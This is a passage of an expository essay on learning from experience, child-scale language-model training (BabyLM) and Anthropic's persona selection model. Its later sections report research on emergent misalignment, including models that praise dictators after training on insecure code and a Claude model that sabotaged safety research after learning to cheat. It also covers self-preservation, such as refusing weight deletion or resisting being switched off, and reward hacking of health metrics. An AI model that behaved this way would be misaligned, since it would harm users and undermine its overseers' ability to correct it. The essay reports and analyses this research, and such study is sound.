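where *A*(0), *B*(0), *M* = Init(φ)

and *A*(*i*+1), *B*(*i*+1) = Update(*M*, *A*(*i*), *B*(*i*), *Env*)

The parameters φ serve as a genome. At "birth", Init turns them into the starting states of Systems A and B and a finished System M. The developmental loop, in the last line, then changes A and B over a lifetime of *K* steps in the environment *Env*, while M stays fixed. At the end, *F* scores the whole lifetime (lower is better), and the evolutionary loop uses the scores to improve φ.

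Dupoux and colleagues argue that people could learn new ways of learning at school even with a fixed System M. The fixed switch can still send a teacher's words to the right place, and Systems A and B can learn study habits from them. They would handcraft only the fitness function, *F*, and the environments, *Env*. That would remove most of the engineering from the learner, but its designers would then have to build everything they care about into *F* or *Env*. A fitness function that rewarded only competence would not favor an honest learner over an equally competent one that cheats.

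### The cost, and the question of control

An entire simulated life is one data point for the outer loop. Dupoux and colleagues expect to need millions of lives, each with millions of learning steps, or at least a trillion steps in all. Suppose each life lasted one simulated year and the simulator ran a thousand times faster than reality. A million lives would take one simulator a thousand years, or ten thousand simulators about five weeks. This assumes someone can build a fast simulator with realistic objects and other people in it, which is itself hard. Dupoux and colleagues think broad autonomous learners are probably decades away. They suggest starting with simple environments and gradually making them more varied, and they don't call for reproducing a living organism in full. Modest systems that adapt to simple surroundings could also use their principles.

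To limit the loss of control that comes with autonomy, they propose to audit System M and let people restrict it. This is sensible because M controls what the machine learns from. But M would be the product of simulated evolution, and its designers might find it as hard to interpret as any other trained network. People will also have to ask whether a machine can suffer if it learns from a bodily signal that works like pain.

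Ali Minai, an engineer who works on biologically inspired AI, is more hopeful and argues that a more natural AI would be safer. The idea has some appeal because people have long experience of interpreting the behavior of animals and children, and may notice fear or frustration in a familiar kind of mind sooner than a fault in an unfamiliar one. If a machine grew up slowly, people would also have time to correct it while it was still weak.

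Neither advantage makes an AI safe. People control most animals by being cleverer or better armed, and they bred dogs for thousands of years to get a companion they could trust. Wolves and chimpanzees are just as natural, and both can injure the families that raise them. An AI with hunger and fear would have its own reasons to resist being switched off, while a language model trained to predict text doesn't get such drives from a body. A more natural machine might be easier to understand, but its safety would depend on which natural drives it had.

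### Sutton's bitter lesson

The case against building on human text goes back to *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay that predates the present language models. Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use computation beat those that rely on built-in human knowledge, "and by a large margin". He attributed this to the falling price of computing. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have today's computers, which leaves human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve their results. But over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it pull ahead.

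The essay advises researchers to stop building in their ideas about space, objects or other minds, and to build in only "meta-methods" that can discover such things, but it doesn't tell them to imitate animals. The plan of Dupoux and colleagues partly follows the advice about meta-methods, because evolution would find the learning rules, but its division into A, B and M is a human theory about minds. Sutton would presumably ask whether a less structured system with the same computing power would do as well.

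Language models only partly fit the lesson. They improve with computation, which is why many people cite the essay in their favor, but they also absorb more human knowledge than any earlier program. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls them both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They scaled enormously at first, but he expects their reliance on the internet, which is finite, to hold them back.

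Patel asked Sutton why a language model couldn't be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton agreed that in principle it could, but objected that researchers who started with human knowledge had always lost to those who didn't. He thought they became attached to that knowledge, though he admitted that this psychological explanation was speculation. The pattern is a fair warning, but the older systems he has in mind relied largely on rules that experts wrote by hand. Gradient descent can revise anything a language model has learned from text, so the model is less likely to remain limited to its creators' ideas.

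### Learning from experience

David Silver, a former student of Sutton's, worked on AlphaGo and its successors. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) want and expect agents to live in one long stream of actions and observations rather than in short conversations. A health assistant, for instance, could follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and adjust its advice based on the results.

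They also want "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. For example, an agent that proposes cake recipes gets a grounded reward when a person eats the cake and rates it. If the agent were trained instead on an expert's guesses from reading the recipes, it couldn't discover a recipe that the expert underrates. Human opinion is still involved in a grounded reward, but as part of the world the agent acts in. Similarly, a dog learns entirely from experience, though much of its experience is of people.

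Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a program that won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Since then, AI systems have proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades, so Silver and Sutton were right that machines could go beyond what human data contains. But the human proofs, though about a thousandth of what AlphaProof learned from, gave it somewhere to start. As Patel pointed out to Sutton, language models reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in 2025 with reinforcement learning on top of pre-training. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because its rules are known and the consequences only have to be computed, while an agent in the physical world has to find out what the consequences are.

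Silver and Sutton add that an agent trained to imitate people inherits their mistakes. An agent trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might explain physics by spirits, and one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. Only contact with the world can correct such errors, but the people who corrected them had first learned the old ideas, as Newton's successors did by reading Newton. The example supports adding experience to inherited knowledge but gives no reason to discard that knowledge.

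Silver and Sutton suggest keeping such agents useful with a two-level reward. If a user says "improve my fitness", a neural network chooses measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps, and combines them into a reward. The agent learns from that reward, while the network gradually corrects its choice of measurements based on how satisfied the user says they are. This has the advantage of needing little human feedback, but it brings back the problem of the unnoticed theft. Users can only complain about what they notice, so an agent that improved the readings without improving their health might go uncorrected for a long time.

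Infants provide some evidence on how much learning involves imitation. Patel thought that babies try to make the sounds they hear from their mothers, while Sutton saw them waving their arms and trying things, with no examples to copy. The research that Dupoux and colleagues review supports Sutton for the first months, since babies' early sounds don't resemble the speech around them and deaf babies make them too. Children do imitate later on, as do several other species, which supports Patel. Patel also cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy the last. Sutton accepted this, but called such copying a small addition to trial and error. Much of what people want AI to do depends on that addition, however small it may be in the life of a squirrel.

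In Sequoia Capital's podcast, Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed give another reason to prefer experience, which they call the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains so many other agents. No agent can learn all of it in advance, so each has to keep adjusting to the part it is in. They also reject training on artificial data, because a simulation is tiny compared with the world and people have to decide what goes into it. When the interviewer replied that newer self-driving car companies had trained largely in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build and repair the simulators. Javed's objection also applies to the millions of simulated lives that Dupoux and colleagues need.

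Sutton went further and said that nobody in the field had learned a model of the world and then planned with it, but MuZero has done that in Go and in video games. Javed's narrower claim, that current systems don't plan with abstractions they have discovered for themselves, is easier to defend. An athlete forms such an abstraction by inventing a private name for one phase of a jump.

### Animals and ghosts

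In October 2025, Karpathy replied to Sutton that animals don't learn from scratch either. His example in Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* is a zebra that runs after its mother within minutes of being born. It hasn't had time to learn this by trial and error, so evolution must have built the ability in. Karpathy said that a single algorithm that learned everything from raw experience would be wonderful, but that he wasn't sure one exists and that animals don't work that way.

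Karpathy doesn't know how to run evolution, so he accepts pre-training as a rough substitute. His essay, as lnebres quotes it, describes the resulting "ghosts" as imperfect replicas, "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents".

He also considers the field's earlier enthusiasm for game-playing agents a misstep. His own web-browsing agent illustrates the problem, since it learned almost nothing by pressing keys at random. This is one project, and a better algorithm might have got further. But both the project and AlphaProof's history suggest that human data is a good place to begin, even if most of the learning later comes from experience.

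By 2026 the two sides were closer than their slogans suggest. Javed told Sequoia Capital that he had no objection to any amount of pre-training, as long as the model could go on learning afterward. Sutton added that prior knowledge and learning should complement each other, and that future robots would probably start as copies of experienced ones. Animals can't start that way, but Sutton accepts the difference because he treats animal learning as a source of inspiration, not a constraint. Karpathy, in turn, listed the lack of continual learning among the main faults of current agents.

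### Can language models keep learning?

Continual learning means taking in new knowledge over time without losing what one already has. Karpathy complained of AI systems in 2025 that "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." That is no longer literally true of an assistant that saves notes and reads them in later conversations. Models also learn within a conversation, and Karpathy thinks a network may run something like a small gradient descent internally as it reads. But neither saving notes nor learning within a conversation changes the model's weights.

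Javed explains why that matters with a human case. Some people lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are, and at first they can't walk at all. Over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. Their brains replace a skill that stopped working after 20 years, and a page of notes about the problem would hardly have been enough for that.

Some developers update their models' weights after release. Javed names Tab and Composer, two models from the coding tool Cursor, whose makers collect data from many users and train on it in batches. Javed wants a model that learns from one person's stream of experience instead, but a simple update on that stream causes catastrophic forgetting, in which training on the new example damages old knowledge.

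Sutton calls this "totally curable". Ordinary gradient descent applies one learning rate to every weight. He would have the system learn a separate rate for each. If the slope is 2, a weight with a rate of 0.1 moves by 0.2, while one with a rate of 0.0001 moves by only 0.0002, which preserves earlier learning. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, because a network loses its initial variety as it trains. His group has published an algorithm for this called continual backprop. Javed doesn't think these methods can simply be applied to an existing model, since a network has to learn its rates along with everything else. No one has yet trained a large model this way, so the cure is still a prediction.

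Other researchers have made progress by training existing models on their own outputs. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes one method, in which a model rewrites new material in its own words and then trains on the rewritten version. This version is already close to what the model would have written, so training on it disturbs the model less. The model loses less of its general abilities and its safety training, which matters if it is to keep its values as it learns.

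*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a model as its own teacher. The model attempts a task, such as writing a program, and gets feedback, such as an error message. A copy of the model, given the feedback, then scores the attempt, and training brings the model closer to the copy's scoring. An error message carries more information than a bare "wrong", which partly addresses Turing's complaint about rewards. The model learned a new set of coding problems and kept more of its earlier abilities than one trained with a standard reinforcement learning method. Training on a fixed set of the teacher's answers worked less well and caused more forgetting.

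Researchers still disagree about how well self-distillation supports continual learning. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* came out in January 2026, followed by *Denser ≠ Better*, on the limits of the approach, in July and *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* in October. Most of this work also concerns training a model on one task after another, which is closer to a series of courses than to an animal's life.

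A few systems adapt while in use. *Continual Learning in Transition* mentions one that answers a question several times, treats the majority answer as correct and updates its weights accordingly. It needs no teacher, but it lacks the ground truth Sutton asks for, because the majority answer can be wrong. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a world model for robots, by Ying Wang, LeCun and others, that responds to mismatches while planning, such as when an object is lighter than expected. This is much closer to surprise in Sutton's sense, although the system is not a language model.

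Benchmarks from 2026 test whether agents built on language models get better with experience. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 professional tasks with five levels each, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best system passed 47.7 percent of the levels and finished 23.3 percent of the tasks. Giving systems feedback after a failure and one chance to revise raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems. Some of that gain may come from the second try itself.

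These scores are better than they sound. An agent with a steady 75 percent chance of passing each level it reached would clear about 46 percent of the levels and finish about 24 percent of the tasks, almost exactly the reported result. A steady rate would mean no improvement if all five levels were equally hard but considerable improvement if the later ones were harder, so we can't tell from the totals whether the agent was learning as it advanced.

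*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) aims to measure learning separately from ability. Its tasks come from six fields, which include database querying, strategic games and forecasting epidemics, according to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026). The tasks in each field share a hidden structure that a model can't know from pre-training. An agent that ignores its earlier attempts should do no better on the last task than on the first, however capable it is. Testing the same agent with and without saved notes, and then with and without weight updates, would show how much each kind of memory contributes.

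## Training language models on what a child hears

Nobody can yet build the autonomous learner that Dupoux and colleagues describe. But researchers can easily test one part of the case for imitating children by training an ordinary language model on about as many words as a child hears.

Children hear very few words by the standards of AI. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech that the child only overhears. At that rate, a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. A model trained on 500 billion tokens gets about 5,000 times as much, and Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, gets about 150,000 times as much. The true ratios are somewhat lower because a token is often only part of a word.

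The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in some ways. A child who hears "ball" may be looking at one and reaching for it, while a text model gets only the word. The child also starts with innate mechanisms that the network lacks. But the word count understates how much exposure to text a model can get, because a developer can run the same text through a network hundreds of times, while a child hears most sentences once.

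### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023, a group of linguists and computer scientists has run BabyLM, a yearly competition to train the best language model on about as many words as a child hears. The main track, Strict, allows 100 million words. Strict-Small allows 10 million, about what a child hears in the first two to five years.

The organizers supply a collection of texts. In the first round, 56 percent of it was transcribed or scripted speech, mostly movie subtitles, and the rest included storybooks and Wikipedia. Only 5 percent was speech to children, but the organizers raised that share to nearly 30 percent in later rounds. Since 2024, teams can also bring their own texts if they stay within the word limit. The official collection is at best a rough approximation of what a child hears. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that models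 trained on it could produce hate speech, so the organizers cleaned it for the fourth round.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, one sentence is grammatical and the other is nearly identical but wrong, such as "the author next to the guards laughs" and "the author next to the guards laugh". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50 percent, and individual people score about 89 percent. Another test, EWoK, measures knowledge of the world in the same way, using plausible and implausible situations. Recent rounds also test how humanlike the models are. For example, *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists a fourth-round test of whether a model learns words in roughly the order that children do.

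### How far 100 million words go

The first round drew 162 models. The winner, ELC-BERT, scored 85 percent on BLiMP after training on 100 million words, while Meta's Llama 2 scored 84 percent after training on 2 trillion tokens, about 20,000 times as much text. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that the next winner, GPT-BERT, scored 86.1 percent with 100 million words and 81.2 percent with 10 million.

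The models did worse on EWoK, which tests knowledge of the world. In 2024 most entries scored close to chance, and the best, GPT-BERT, scored 58.4 percent. The organizers suggest that the texts may not contain the knowledge being tested, or that these networks pick up patterns of language more easily than facts about objects and people.

The winners did not learn grammar the way children do, either. ELC-BERT went through its 100 million words more than 450 times, for a total of over 40 billion. GPT-BERT spent most of its training predicting hidden words from the words on both sides, but a child listening to a sentence can't use its end to work out the middle.

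In 2025 the organizers limited training to about ten passes through the text. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best grammar scores on the fourth round's leaderboard in May 2026 were 80.75 percent for English, 81.7 percent for Dutch and 78.6 percent for Chinese. The English score is about five points below the 2024 record, so some of that record may have come from repeating the text more times, although teams could still submit better models after May. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that networks that read in both directions also won all three tracks of a separate Chinese competition with 18 teams.

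BLiMP mostly covers constructions that are common in any large body of text. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) looks at harder cases, which linguists have used to argue that children must have innate knowledge of grammar. One concerns yes-or-no questions. To turn "the dog is hungry" into a question, a child could move the first "is" to the front or move the main verb. Both rules give "is the dog hungry?" But they give different results for "the dog that is sleeping is hungry", where the first rule produces the ungrammatical "is the dog that sleeping is hungry?" Children learn the right rule even though they rarely hear sentences that would show which one it is.

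Networks trained on transcripts of conversations with children tended to follow the wrong rule. On a wider set of such constructions, GPT-2 scored 65 percent after 10 million words, and on forming questions it did little better than chance, even after 50 million. Studies suggest that children process grammar much as adults do by around the age of five, when they have heard about 50 million words. GPT-2 is a weak learner by BabyLM standards, scoring 75 percent on BLiMP after 100 million words, so a better design might score higher on these tests too. Still, Bazin and colleagues are right that these results don't refute the argument for innate knowledge, though the results don't prove it either.

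Wilcox (2025) concludes from the first round that models can learn robust generalizations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet by mechanisms that are plausible for people. This conclusion is about the amount of data. A separate claim is that children learn efficiently because of what they hear, or because it comes in a helpful order. To test that claim, researchers have to keep the amount of data fixed and change its content or order.

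### Talking to a model as if to a child

Adults speak to small children in short, repetitive sentences, many of them questions. In 2021, Philip Huebner and colleagues trained a small network on 5 million words of this speech and found that it learned grammar about as well as a much larger network trained on 30 billion words of adult text. This suggested that parents' speech might be unusually good training data.

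Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues checked this in English, French and German in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025). They trained two kinds of network on speech to children and on equal amounts of Wikipedia. On BLiMP, networks trained on the two sources tied. Training on speech to children gave better results on Zorro, a grammar test that uses simple words, but only with one kind of network, and part of the advantage came from items about questions, which made up 40 percent of the English utterances to children. Networks trained on Wikipedia were better at matching subjects with verbs in all three languages. In French, for example, the networks that predict the next word scored 80 percent after training on Wikipedia and 64 percent after training on speech to children. Padovani and colleagues then built a new test that balanced how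 often each word appeared in the two sources, and still found no advantage for speech to children.

In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) compared more sources of training text. They trained GPT-2 on about 29 million words from each source, then tested it on Zorro and on whether its measures of word similarity matched people's judgments.

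| Training text | Grammar score | Agreement with people on word similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with children | 78.3% | 0.24 |
| Conversations with children, invented by GPT-4 | 78.5% | 0.42 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 |
| Movie and TV subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9% | 0.42 |

Training on real conversations with children gave the worst result on word similarity and was no better than training on Wikipedia for grammar. With RoBERTa, a network that fills in hidden words, the real conversations came last on both tests, scoring 58.4 percent on grammar against 78.5 percent for the invented ones. The invented conversations covered older children and more varied situations, and they had none of the garbled words found in transcripts. Conversation may well help a small network, but the way parents talk to toddlers doesn't seem to be the reason.

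Other experiments also suggest that the advantage comes from speech in general rather than speech to children in particular. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, removed information about sentence structure from the training text and tested how well networks still learned what verbs mean. The removal did less harm to networks trained on speech, whether to children or between adults, than to those trained on writing.

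Transcripts leave out melody and emphasis, which could be what makes parents' speech useful. Gelderloos, Chrupała and Alishahi therefore trained networks on sound in *Learning to Understand Child-directed and Adult-directed Speech* (2020). Networks trained on speech to children did better at first, but those trained on speech to adults caught up and then generalized better. The same happened when synthetic voices made the two kinds of speech sound alike, so the words probably mattered more than the tone.

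### From simple to complex

Children hear simple sentences first and harder ones later, and 13 of the 31 teams in the first round of BabyLM tried to copy this with a curriculum. They sorted sentences by length, word frequency or grammatical complexity. Most saw no consistent benefit, though a curriculum brought a significant improvement in one case. Warstadt and colleagues found that the most consistent gains came from changes to the network's architecture, the training objective and the preparation of the data, and from careful tuning.

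Contextualizer, one of the entries classed as a curriculum, won a track that allowed extra material besides text. It trained on one source at a time, such as subtitles or storybooks, but it shuffled the order of the sources on every pass, so a steady progression from easy to hard can't explain its success. It also recombined pieces of text in 40 ways to create new training examples.

The organizers of the second round estimated the effect of each approach statistically. New training objectives were associated with scores 4.5 points higher, new datasets with scores 4.8 points higher, and curricula with scores 3.6 points lower, though the result for curricula just missed the usual threshold for significance. Teams that tried to build human knowledge of grammar into their models scored 7.3 points lower. Teams chose their own methods, so these differences may reflect which approaches weaker teams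 preferred. Curricula were again the most popular approach in 2025, but Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, don't count them among the most effective.

Feng, Goodman and Frank ran a more direct test. They sorted real conversations into five groups by the child's age and trained GPT-2 ten times on each group before moving to the next. It scored 75.6 percent on a grammar test with the youngest children first, 77.6 percent with the oldest first and 76.9 percent in random order. These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. If starting with the oldest did help slightly, the reason may be forgetting, because a network that finishes on conversations with toddlers has just been trained on the simple words that the test uses.

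Order within a conversation mattered a little more. When Feng and colleagues shuffled the utterances in each real conversation, the grammar score fell by about one point for GPT-2 and two for RoBERTa, even though the test consists of single sentences.

There is some evidence that natural order helps in vision. Feng and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which networks trained on recordings from infants ended up doing better if they got the recordings in order of age than in reverse. In language, the orderings with a large effect depend on the network's own progress. The 2025 winner on 10 million words, for instance, kept hiding the words it still predicted badly. A good teacher also concentrates on what a pupil finds hard, though few would do it by hiding words. All of these tests measure ability, so they don't show whether order matters for teaching a model values.

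### One family's recordings

A mixture of texts from many sources doesn't resemble what any one child hears. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) used recordings from cameras that children aged 6 to 36 months wore at home. They trained a separate network on the transcripts from each of 20 English-speaking families, and others on mixtures. They gave the networks none of the video.

A family's transcripts contained about 142,000 tokens on average, and GPT-2 scored 55 percent on grammar after training on one family, where guessing gives 50 percent. It scored 58 percent after training on the family with the most data, 726,000 tokens, and 67 percent after training on all 20 families, 2.8 million tokens. Every network scored close to chance on tests of world knowledge. We can infer little from these scores about what a child could learn in the same home, because the cameras recorded only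 a small part of what each child heard.

Networks trained on speech from different families varied more than the amount of text could explain. The best predictors of this variation included the variety of the vocabulary and the back-and-forth between caregiver and child, which developmental psychologists also consider important. The probabilities the networks gave to words were also related to the ages at which children learned them. This is a real similarity between networks and children, although it could arise partly because both learn common words first.

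Variety between families helped less than one might expect. A network trained on a mixture of data from 20 families, cut down to the size of the largest family's data, scored 57 percent on grammar, slightly less than one trained on the largest family alone. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) similarly found that mixing in more children's language improved a network's predictions of new conversations more clearly than it improved grammar.

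Adding images has not closed the gap so far. In the 2024 round, teams entered eight models trained on text and captioned pictures, and none beat the organizers' own models. But captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a child's experience. A caption describes what is in the picture, whereas parents often talk about things out of sight, and the child can turn around to look for them.

### Learning with a teacher

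Children also get replies to what they say. In 2025, BabyLM added a track in which a larger model could teach the student model, provided that the student didn't copy the teacher's internal workings. In the organizers' example, GPT-2 read the first half of a passage and wrote a continuation. Llama 3.1 corrected the continuation's grammar, coherence and relevance. GPT-2 was then trained on the corrected version, and afterward trained to prefer it to its own attempt.

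This student averaged 54.1 on language tasks, compared with 55.4 for a GPT-2 trained only on the standard texts. On the tests of humanlike behavior, it scored 20.4 and the GPT-2 scored 17.1. The winning team had Llama grade its student's story completions and used the grades as rewards. Its model scored 54.4 and 20.8, hardly different from the organizers' example. The best model trained on text alone reached 63 on the language tasks. None of the entries with a teacher beat the entries in the Strict track. The organizers dropped the separate track in 2026, partly because it attracted few teams.

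A teacher model that corrects a student model's writing captures only a small part of what a parent does. Parents usually respond to what a toddler says and rarely correct the wording. A child who asks for juice learns from the response whether the request worked, whereas the BabyLM student models had nothing to request.

### Better lessons or a better learner

Feng, Goodman and Frank conclude that children probably owe their efficiency to how they learn rather than to better language data. Bazin and colleagues leave two possibilities open. Speech to children may be no more informative than adult text, in which case children must have very different inductive biases from networks. Or children may respond to something that text leaves out, such as whether the speaker is their caregiver. In both cases, a feature of childhood could help children a great deal without helping GPT-2.

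A BabyLM participant writing in The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) is more optimistic, and thinks some inspiration from human learning can improve models. Parents, for example, often repeat themselves in different words, as in "Where's your shoe? Can you find your shoe?" In 2024, Akari Haga and colleagues used GPT-4 to write such rephrasings, and found that changing the share of rephrasings in the training text could improve a model's scores, though the effect followed no simple pattern.

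Changes to the model have had larger effects than most changes to its training material. In the first round, the organizers' best simple model scored 75 percent on BLiMP and the winner scored 85 percent, with the same 100 million words, about ten years of what a child hears. Some of that difference arose because the winner went through the text 450 times and the simple model only 20, whereas a child hears those years of speech once.

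## Human-like characters in systems trained on human text

Even if a network learns in a completely different way from a child, it learns from sentences that people wrote or spoke, and much of what people write is about other people. This suggests considering the network and the character it plays separately. The network and its training may be very unlike a brain and a childhood, while the character is human-like because the network learned it from human text.

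Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) developed this position in detail in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on a research blog of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They credit the basic idea to earlier writers.

### An author and its characters

To predict text well, a network has to predict people. A Claude base model, which has had only pre-training, completed a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write a sensible ending, the model needs some record of what each character wants and knows. Marks and colleagues therefore compare the network to an author and call its characters personas. These include people and AI systems, both real and fictional.

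A base model can already serve as a crude chatbot if the developer gives it a document laid out as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant" and has it predict the Assistant's next lines. Post-training then adjusts those lines. According to the persona selection model, this refines the Assistant's character, but users are still talking to a character in a text. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the post, adds that we can discuss the Assistant's psychology as we discuss Hamlet's, even though Hamlet isn't real.

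The theory treats training as a way of settling who the Assistant is. Pre-training leaves the network with many possible Assistants, some more probable than others, and each later training example works like a piece of evidence. If *h* is one possible character, *x* the request and *y* the response, Bayes' rule gives

P(*h* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*h*) × P(*y* | *x*, *h*)

A character becomes more probable if it was especially likely to give that response. The claim is that gradient descent has roughly this effect, even if nothing in the network carries out this calculation. To predict what a training example will teach, a developer should ask what sort of character would give this answer to this request, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character.

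Suppose the Assistant fills in a few lines of a program and adds a security hole that nobody asked for. With invented numbers for three possible characters, one such example would have this effect:

| Possible character | Probability before | Chance of adding the hole | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and helpful | 97% | 1% | 45% |
| Careless | 2% | 20% | 18% |
| Malicious | 1% | 80% | 37% |

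The malicious character gains the most probability, although it was the least likely at the start. If the user had asked for the hole, perhaps to teach a class, all three characters would have been about equally likely to write it, so their probabilities would not have changed.

Training leaves several characters possible, so a conversation can still change how likely the model is to play each one. Marks and colleagues use this to explain why a prompt full of examples of the Assistant obeying harmful requests can get it to obey another.

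The rule can also help a developer choose between answers that seem equally good. Suppose the developer wants an assistant to keep its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) secret. "I do not have a system prompt" and "I cannot disclose my system prompt" both keep the secret, but the first is a lie, so training on it should make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere. Parents worry about white lies for much the same reason. Yudkowsky's detached lever argument is weaker here, because the lesson doesn't depend on a child's innate drives.

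### Bad code and bad characters

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow bad lesson to bad behavior in general. It affected 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 percent of answers to 48 questions the team had chosen in advance, so most answers were still normal.

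Anthropic saw something similar after it trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks. Claude went on to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. According to the persona selection model, both cases occur because someone who cheats, or slips security holes into other people's programs, is more likely than average to be malicious in other ways.

The theory also predicts a remedy. When Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Inoculation prompting applies this by adding a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompt, so that the behavior no longer suggests a bad character. Asking Claude to cheat during training removed the talk of world domination. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise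 for real bullying teaches the child to be a bully.

The comparison is good, but a child in a school play also has sympathy for real victims and friends they could lose. An inoculated model has only the framing of its training examples and whatever character it had before that training.

One reader of the post objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless, so if the model had stayed harmless, a supporter could have said that it had taken on the character of a careless programmer. The objection is fair about the size of the effect, because nobody had measured numbers like those in the table beforehand. But the theory constrains the direction more. As long as malicious programmers are more likely than others to add such vulnerabilities, their share should rise, even if the share of careless ones rises too.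 The training examples also looked more deliberate than ordinary bad code, since the user asked for a few lines and those lines always contained a vulnerability.

A model trained to use archaic names for birds answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and gave the number of US states as 38. Researchers trained another model to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, in which the first film takes place, it behaved like the evil Terminator of that film. None of its training examples showed the evil Terminator, so the behavior must have come from what the model had already learned about the films.

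Training a model on facts about the Assistant can have a similar effect, even without examples of the behavior. Researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German", and it then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five models to give different answers about what "I" refers to. The answers contained no preferences or intentions. Models that had learned "I am my weights" refused a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before. They mostly accepted being shut down if an identical copy would continue, as someone who believed the statement might.

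### Does the evidence come from one character?

Nadaf tested the persona account of emergent misalignment against a rival account, on which training changes whatever weights help with the narrow task, and some of those weights happen to affect other behavior. The persona account predicts that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over several subjects will cause more general misalignment, because a person who gives bad advice on four subjects is probably worse than one who gives bad advice only on medicine. The rival account suggests that spreading the data will dilute the effect. Nadaf found more misalignment when the data covered several subjects, even after allowing for its greater variety.

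The same experiments gave weaker support for the classroom framing. After training on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the educational version. The first training step pushed the model slightly more toward misaligned answers when the code had no innocent explanation, but this difference did not appear in the finished models' answers. These results come from one 14-billion-parameter model, and the rates were low throughout, so they are more a failed replication on a small model than a refutation.

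Inoculation prompting, such as requesting insecure code during training, may also protect the Assistant by teaching the behavior to a different character. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models, each under one of 15 system prompts, to pick up a habit such as flattering the user or mentioning goblins. Models that learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" also did so under other prompts. But the further a prompt moved the network's internal activity from its usual state as an assistant, the more the habit stayed confined to that prompt. The correlation averaged 0.72 in one kind of model and 0.59 in the other. Prompts to play an angel or a competitor don't call for mentioning goblins, so distance from the usual role seems to matter by itself.

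Harmful training may not select a consistently malicious character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a separate copy of a model on each of six kinds of harmful data and asked each copy whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI system. The models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96 percent of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice always chose the aligned description, although they also gave many harmful answers. The insecure-code model identified its harmless answers as its own 97 percent of the time, but its harmful answers only 14 percent of the time.

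A malicious character might lie about itself, which would be consistent with the theory, but the theory doesn't explain why bad lawyers would lie and bad doctors confess. Weckauff and colleagues also found that the internal patterns for harmful behavior and for self-description were nearly independent. Training seems able to change one trait without changing the rest of the personality to match.

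*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful training may also damage a model's ability to play different characters. After such training, models gave more extreme answers when filling in questionnaires as various characters, and were less consistent when answering the same question repeatedly in the same role. In one large model, the internal differences between characters had shrunk to fewer dimensions. Some emergent misalignment may therefore occur because the network has become worse at telling characters apart.

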